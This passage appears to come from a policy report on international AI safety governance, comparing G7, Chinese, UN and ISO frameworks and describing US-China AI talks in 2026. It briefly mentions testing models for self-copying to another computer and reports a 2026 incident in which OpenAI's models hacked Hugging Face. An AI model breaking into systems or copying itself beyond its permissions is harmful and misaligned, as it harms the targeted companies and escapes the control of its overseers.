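Mutual recognition means that regulators accept each other's tests in place of their own. A Japanese agency might accept a Chinese laboratory's finding that a model can't help anyone build a weapon. Even the "like-minded" governments at Bletchley were wary of this. The UK government's statement on safety testing from their session supports tests before and after deployment, but "without prejudice" to each government's responsibility to protect its own citizens. Each government could therefore still repeat a test that another had done.

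Linked institutions would exchange information or staff, or take decisions together. WAICO has a mandate to cooperate with other international organisations but has not begun work. The most visible current link is Yoshua Bengio, who chairs the scientific report that grew out of Bletchley and co-chairs the UN's scientific panel.

Governments don't have to go through these levels in order. For example, China and the United States have agreed to alert each other to serious AI incidents without having a common test of what counts as serious.

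### One risk assessment under five frameworks

A hypothetical developer in Singapore has trained a powerful open-weight model and wants customers in both Japan and China. Before release, its staff test whether the model would break into software, copy itself to another computer or help a novice make a pathogen. They record the model version, the questions, the settings, the scores and who decided it was safe to release.

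Besides the three initiatives, the developer might follow two more technical documents. China's AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0, from September 2025, is voluntary guidance. ISO/IEC 42001, from December 2023, is an international standard for how organisations manage AI. It covers who is responsible, how staff assess risks, what records they keep and how they correct problems. An outside auditor can certify that an organisation meets it. The table shows how much of the developer's file would be useful under each document.

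| Framework | What it covers at this step | What the developer can reuse | What the developer would have to add |
|---|---|---|---|
| G7 Code of Conduct, action 1 | Internal and independent external tests at several points before release; traceable data, processes and decisions | The whole file | Outside testers; the rest of the seven kinds of risk |
| Global AI Governance Initiative, point 5 | Tests by level of risk; AI that people can review, monitor and trace | The whole file | A risk level, though the initiative has no scale |
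| Bletchley Declaration | Safety tests and evaluations; openness about plans to measure and reduce harmful capabilities | A public summary | Nothing specific |
| China's Framework 2.0 | Classifying risks and grading them by use, capability and scale | Results on weapons, hacking and loss of control | A grade on the Chinese scale |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | A documented, repeatable way to assess risks and impacts | The procedure and the records | A management system for the whole organisation; an audit, if it wants a certificate |

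Most of the file is reusable because the documents call for similar evidence. They match most clearly on traceability. The G7 wants developers to be able to trace "datasets, processes, and decisions", and China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs wants AI that can be "reviewed, monitored, and traced", so a single log could provide evidence for both.

The developer's judgment about whether the risk is acceptable is much harder to transfer. Suppose novices using the model get 30 of 100 laboratory planning tasks right, while novices with only a search engine get 20 right. Officials in Tokyo and Beijing could both use those figures. But neither the G7's code nor China's initiative states whether ten extra tasks are too many, so the developer could call the risk acceptable and a Chinese regulator could call it serious, even if both accepted the evidence.

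ISO/IEC 42001 doesn't settle this either, because each organisation sets its own criteria for acceptable risk. The certificate covers how the organisation manages AI, not how safe a particular model is, so two developers who disagreed about those ten tasks could both hold one. Even so, the standard is probably the best common ground available. China adopted the text as a national standard in 2024, so auditors in Shanghai and Tokyo can work from the same requirements. In action 10 of its code, the G7 also encourages developers to use international standards.

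Tests of political content are the least reusable. In 2023 TC260, China's cybersecurity standards committee, published a draft standard for chatbots that requires a bank of at least 2,000 test questions. Staff put at least 1,000 of these to the model, and at least 90% of the answers must be acceptable. Unacceptable answers include those that incite subversion of state power. A model that refused to discuss criticism of the Chinese government could do well on this test, but a tester looking for "threats to democratic values and human rights", one of the G7's seven kinds of risk, might record the same refusals as a fault. The developer would need two sets of tests, and perhaps two versions of the model.

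China's technical guidance grew out of its diplomacy. In early November 2023, while governments were meeting at Bletchley, an official from China's internet regulator proposed using the Global AI Governance Initiative to guide standards development, SESEC reported. TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework (V1.0)*, the predecessor of version 2.0, lists implementing the initiative as one of its purposes. A foreign company that uses the Chinese framework is therefore working with a version of the 2023 initiative, even if its own government has never endorsed it.

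### What published comparisons have found

No published study appears to match all five documents clause by clause. The closest comparisons cover either fewer documents or much broader questions.

Habuka and Socol de la Osa compared the G7 code with the policies of G7 members and found them aligned. This was likely, since ministers from the same governments had endorsed the package containing the code in December 2023. The finding suggests that a developer could reuse most of its work within the G7, but the comparison did not include China.

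*World AI Cooperation Organisation established in Shanghai* reports that a Chinese body, the Zhongjiao Open Source Innovation Research Institute, compared the Chinese and American approaches and found five deep divisions, including multilateral versus unilateral governance and open supply chains versus "bloc fragmentation". The institute gave China the more flattering description in every pair. It also counted the Hiroshima AI Process as an exclusive American-led club, which is hard to reconcile with the fact that eight countries belong to both the process's Friends Group and WAICO. Its facts also need checking, since it credits WAICO with a dedicated fund for training and computing that Magliveras does not mention in his account of the agreement.

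The Chinese institute's list of possible areas for cooperation is more useful because it runs against the rest of its argument. The list includes cross-border crime, the risk of AI helping to make biological weapons, technical standards for civilian AI, and joint help for countries in Africa, Southeast Asia and Latin America. The institute sees the two systems as philosophically opposed but still thinks they could harmonise standards, so philosophy is unlikely to be the only obstacle.

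A study by Sandia National Laboratories, a US government nuclear weapons laboratory, listed similar difficulties. *Challenges and Opportunities for US China Collaboration on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2025) named commercial competition, the UN's role and differences in values as the main challenges. Its suggested next steps included talks on military AI and a leaders' summit that covered AI. Both governments acted on similar ideas the following year.

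### WAICO, the OECD and technical bodies

WAICO, the OECD and the Chinese government all say they want interoperability. WAICO's founding agreement lists it among its functions, along with "convergence with the process within the U.N. framework". The Chinese government's thirteen-point *Global AI Governance Action Plan* of July 2025 calls for greater "inclusivity and interoperability of the standards system". The OECD says the second version of its questionnaire for developers supports interoperability because it follows the G7 code and other widely used approaches to risk.

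An organisation can support interoperability and still hope that others will adopt its own format. WAICO's mandate to align rules covers its members, none of which belongs to the G7. If they all adopted one Chinese-drafted standard, trade and testing among them would be easier, but they could find it harder to use test results from Japan or Europe. The OECD has a similar problem, because a common form for mostly American, Japanese and French companies does little to connect them with Chinese ones.

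The OECD, however, now lets organisations refer in their reports to tools in its public catalogue of ways to test and measure AI, and they can add their own tools to the catalogue. If a Chinese testing tool were listed there, a Japanese company could name it in a G7 report without the two governments having to negotiate.

The G7's leaders have shown less interest. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*, a Brookings briefing (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026), reports that the leaders' texts from the June 2026 summit in Évian did not mention the Hiroshima AI Process. The new questionnaire had come out less than three weeks before the summit. The OECD's staff can continue the work without the leaders' attention, but they would need the leaders' support for anything as political as an agreement with WAICO.

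Cooperation may be easier to start in technical bodies. In July 2026, at a summit run by the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the UN's telecoms agency, a Chinese government research academy invited organisations around the world to pool their benchmarks and capacity for testing AI models. The ITU was also holding a workshop there on its own benchmarking work. China and all the G7 countries belong to the ITU, so none of them would have to join a rival's organisation to take part. However, Western institutes may see the offer as an attempt to set the tests and decline before seeing the benchmarks.

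### The UN's panel and Global Dialogue

In August 2025, the UN General Assembly set the terms for two bodies on AI. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI assesses evidence, and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance gives governments a place to discuss it. The panel has 40 members from all five of the UN's regional groups. The Assembly approved their appointment in February 2026 by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay against, the Associated Press reported.

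The United States has about 75% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers and China has about 15%, according to the panel's preliminary report. The other 191 UN members share the remaining tenth. This concentration helps explain why so many governments care about access. It also limits what the UN could achieve on safety without the United States and China, since an agreement that left them out would miss most of the places where developers train the largest models.

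The panel also found that the length of software tasks AI agents can handle was doubling every four to seven months, while reliable ways to control the agents lagged behind. Its co-chairs made no policy recommendations because they thought recommendations would politicise the evidence. Even so, researchers argued in Tech Policy Press that the report had not established the panel's independence.

The dialogue first met in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026, after six months of consultations and more than 1,500 written submissions. Tanner and colleagues describe it as the first international AI forum to bring all 193 member states together with companies, researchers and civil society groups. Governments were the only group to put capacity building first, while most other groups put safety first. China's emphasis on helping developing countries is therefore close to what governments in general asked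 for, and the G7 code's emphasis on safety is closer to the priorities of most other groups.

At the opening, António Guterres called for guaranteed access for developing countries, a pledge on child safety and controls on autonomous weapons. The European Commission's representative asked for a credible, independent scientific baseline and warned of a race to the bottom. The United States took part only at working level, through a White House science adviser who talked about adoption, economic growth and liberty.

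The session produced no binding rules, and the dialogue was never designed to make any. At a private discussion that Tanner and colleagues summarise, several experts saw the Geneva meeting as an opportunity for poorer countries to shape AI governance, while others found it abstract. The experts also noted that the panel's mandate lasts three years, but the dialogue is due to meet only once more, in New York in May 2027. Unless the General Assembly extends the dialogue, the panel could still be producing evidence after governments have lost the forum meant for discussing it.

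Trump made his opposition more explicit in September, when he told the General Assembly that the United States rejected any "globalist scheme" to control AI, according to Roytburg (2026), in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*. The next day, the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI asked the Security Council for shared rules. Pakistan, a founding signatory of WAICO, warned the council that safety measures "must not become instruments of denial of technology". China made almost exactly the same complaint in 2023, but Pakistan also has good reasons of its own to make it.

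### The US-China talks of 2026

The American government has been more willing to deal with China directly than through the UN. ChinaFile's *Are There Any Good Ideas for AI Governance?* reports that during Trump's visit to Beijing in May 2026, his treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the "two AI superpowers" would begin talks and draw up a protocol. But *Trump-Xi 2026 Summits* (2026), from the Washington think tank CSIS, summarises the view of two CSIS analysts that the visit showed how little progress the countries had made on AI, cyber operations and export controls.

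The formal talks began in New York in September, when Bessent met the Chinese vice premier He Lifeng. Bessent proposed that each country notify the other of AI incidents affecting national security. The two sides kept chip controls off the agenda, according to *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026). This was the countries' first AI dialogue under Trump. Roytburg calls it their first overall, but American and Chinese officials had met in Geneva in May 2024 to discuss AI risk.

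By the end of Xi's visit to Washington that week, the governments had agreed to set up the channel. The White House also announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" that would meet by November (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). But Trump publicly took a different position, writing on the morning of the summit that he wanted to leave the subject "exactly where it is" and that China agreed. Hours later Xi, standing beside him, called for AI that is "always under human control", the phrase from China's 2023 initiative.

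On 10 November Bessent said he expected the two countries to exchange good practice on testing advanced models before release, according to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Such an exchange would bring the talks close to the agenda both countries accepted at Bletchley. Neither government has promised to slow development.

The leaders met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. In a television interview the next day, Bessent said they had agreed that humans should always be involved in major military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). That goes beyond the military clause in China's initiative, which names no specific limit. But how much the agreement would restrict military AI depends on what "involved" means, since the word covers both an officer who approves a list of 50 targets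 in ten minutes and one who spends an hour on each target.

Public statements also leave unclear who will staff the incident channel and what should happen after an alert, as EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) pointed out. A case from the summer of 2026 shows why the alert threshold matters. OpenAI's models hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models, and Hugging Face defended itself with a Chinese open-weight model because the safeguards on closed American models hindered its response. Washington might never report such an incident to Beijing if the threshold were high, but with a low threshold it would have to describe an American company's security failure to its main rival.

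Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed to the Security Council that governments start with small agreements, such as a ban on using AI to make biological weapons. They would then develop ways to verify each other's promises, and only after that build a global alert system. The United States and China have started with the alerts. This is quicker because neither country has to inspect the other, but each will hear only what the other decides to report.

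### Chips, copied models and lost trust

On 16 November, three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department tightened its chip rules again. The new rule covers remote access, in which a Chinese company rents computing power from a data centre abroad instead of importing chips. It requires a licence for advanced chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, and it took effect on the day the leaders met, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster. Bessent said that Nvidia's H200 was still the most advanced chip China could buy under licence, and that Chinese companies had ordered few.

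Remote-access controls put pressure on countries that deal with both sides. Malaysia did not have to choose between the Friends Group and WAICO, but a Malaysian data centre that wants both American chips and large Chinese customers may now have to choose between them unless it gets a licence. Analysts quoted in CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) expected the latest curbs to test the improvement in relations.

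The US State Department launched Pax Silica in December 2025 as a grouping to secure supply chains for chips, AI and critical minerals. It had 24 signatories by late June 2026. Kazakhstan joined at that month's summit and signed the WAICO agreement three weeks later, so even Pax Silica, which is much closer to a bloc than the Hiroshima AI Process, has not required exclusive membership.

Distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's outputs, is a newer source of distrust. On 8 September three American security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of distilling American models on an "industrial scale", The Next Web reported. Anthropic had warned in May that distillation and gaps in export controls could help Chinese laboratories come within months of American ones, according to Fudan University. Chinese officials defended distillation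 as a standard technique in talks in July, Reuters reported. An American official told Reuters that distillation was the main reason for China's progress, while two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several.

The accusations make shared testing harder because testing a model for dangerous abilities looks much like distilling it. Both involve sending the model thousands of varied questions and storing the answers. An American developer looking at its logs could struggle to tell a Chinese safety institute from a Chinese competitor, and would have good reason to block both.

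Secrecy adds to the problem. An American executive order of June 2026 set up a classified process for deciding which models count as "covered frontier models", and a voluntary scheme that gives the government up to 30 days' access before release. If the results of these pre-release checks are also classified, American officials could tell Chinese officials that a model had passed but not how they knew. China would then have to trust the result without the stronger basis that mutual recognition is meant to have.

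### Convergence or lasting division

People who expect convergence mostly point to dangers that threaten both the United States and China. In April 2024, the Center for a New American Security (CNAS 2024) recommended that the two governments build on the Bletchley Declaration by sharing standards and procedures for testing AI. It considered this politically achievable because most of the work concerns civilian systems. Bessent's statement about exchanging testing practices, made two and a half years later in November 2026, suggests the recommendation was sound.

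The business scholar S. Alex Yang and the law scholar Angela Huyue Zhang argued for putting AI risk at the top of the US-China agenda after Anthropic's Mythos model showed how good AI had become at hacking. Tech Policy Press' *Trump-Xi Summit in Beijing Should Make Shared AI Risks a Priority* quotes them and adds that American and Chinese experts already broadly agree on which uses are harmful and which countermeasures are reasonable. A cyberattack that closed many of China's factories would also hurt the countries that buy from them, so the United States has an interest in China's defences as well as its own. Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment made a more modest case in May 2026, writing that "there will never be a good time for U.S.-China AI diplomacy" but that 2026 was much better than 2024.

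Those who expect division focus more on markets and power. Chatham House described the United States and China as "running very different races", with China spreading cheap open-weight models and using WAICO to write rules for their use, while the leading American companies keep their models closed. It also noted that human control in China effectively means control by Communist Party bodies. If so, the two countries could agree on the phrase "human control" but disagree about who should exercise it. The Zhongjiao institute sees an equally deep divide but blames the United States.

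Bessent belongs partly in both camps. He has done more than any other American official to start the talks, but he said in the same speech that the two countries' approaches "will not always converge", according to *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026). He also wants American laboratories to keep their lead as a defence against Chinese models. Trump repeated in Shenzhen that he opposes global AI rules, while Xi asked for coordination on safety, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026).

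The United States and China are more likely to agree on tests for a few extreme dangers than on trade, political content or who writes the rules. Neither government gains if a terrorist gets help with a pathogen, but on the other issues one side's gain is often the other's loss. Shared tests are therefore a realistic aim for the next few years, while mutual recognition is a long way off.

A joint test of an open-weight Chinese model such as Kimi K3 would avoid many of the obstacles. American, Japanese and Chinese institutes could each run the model on their own computers, ask it the same questions about weapons and hacking, and compare the scores. No company would have to open a closed model to a foreign government, and nobody could mistake the testers for competitors stealing a model's outputs. The institutes would still have to keep the most dangerous questions and answers secret, and Beijing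 would have to go on letting foreigners download the weights.
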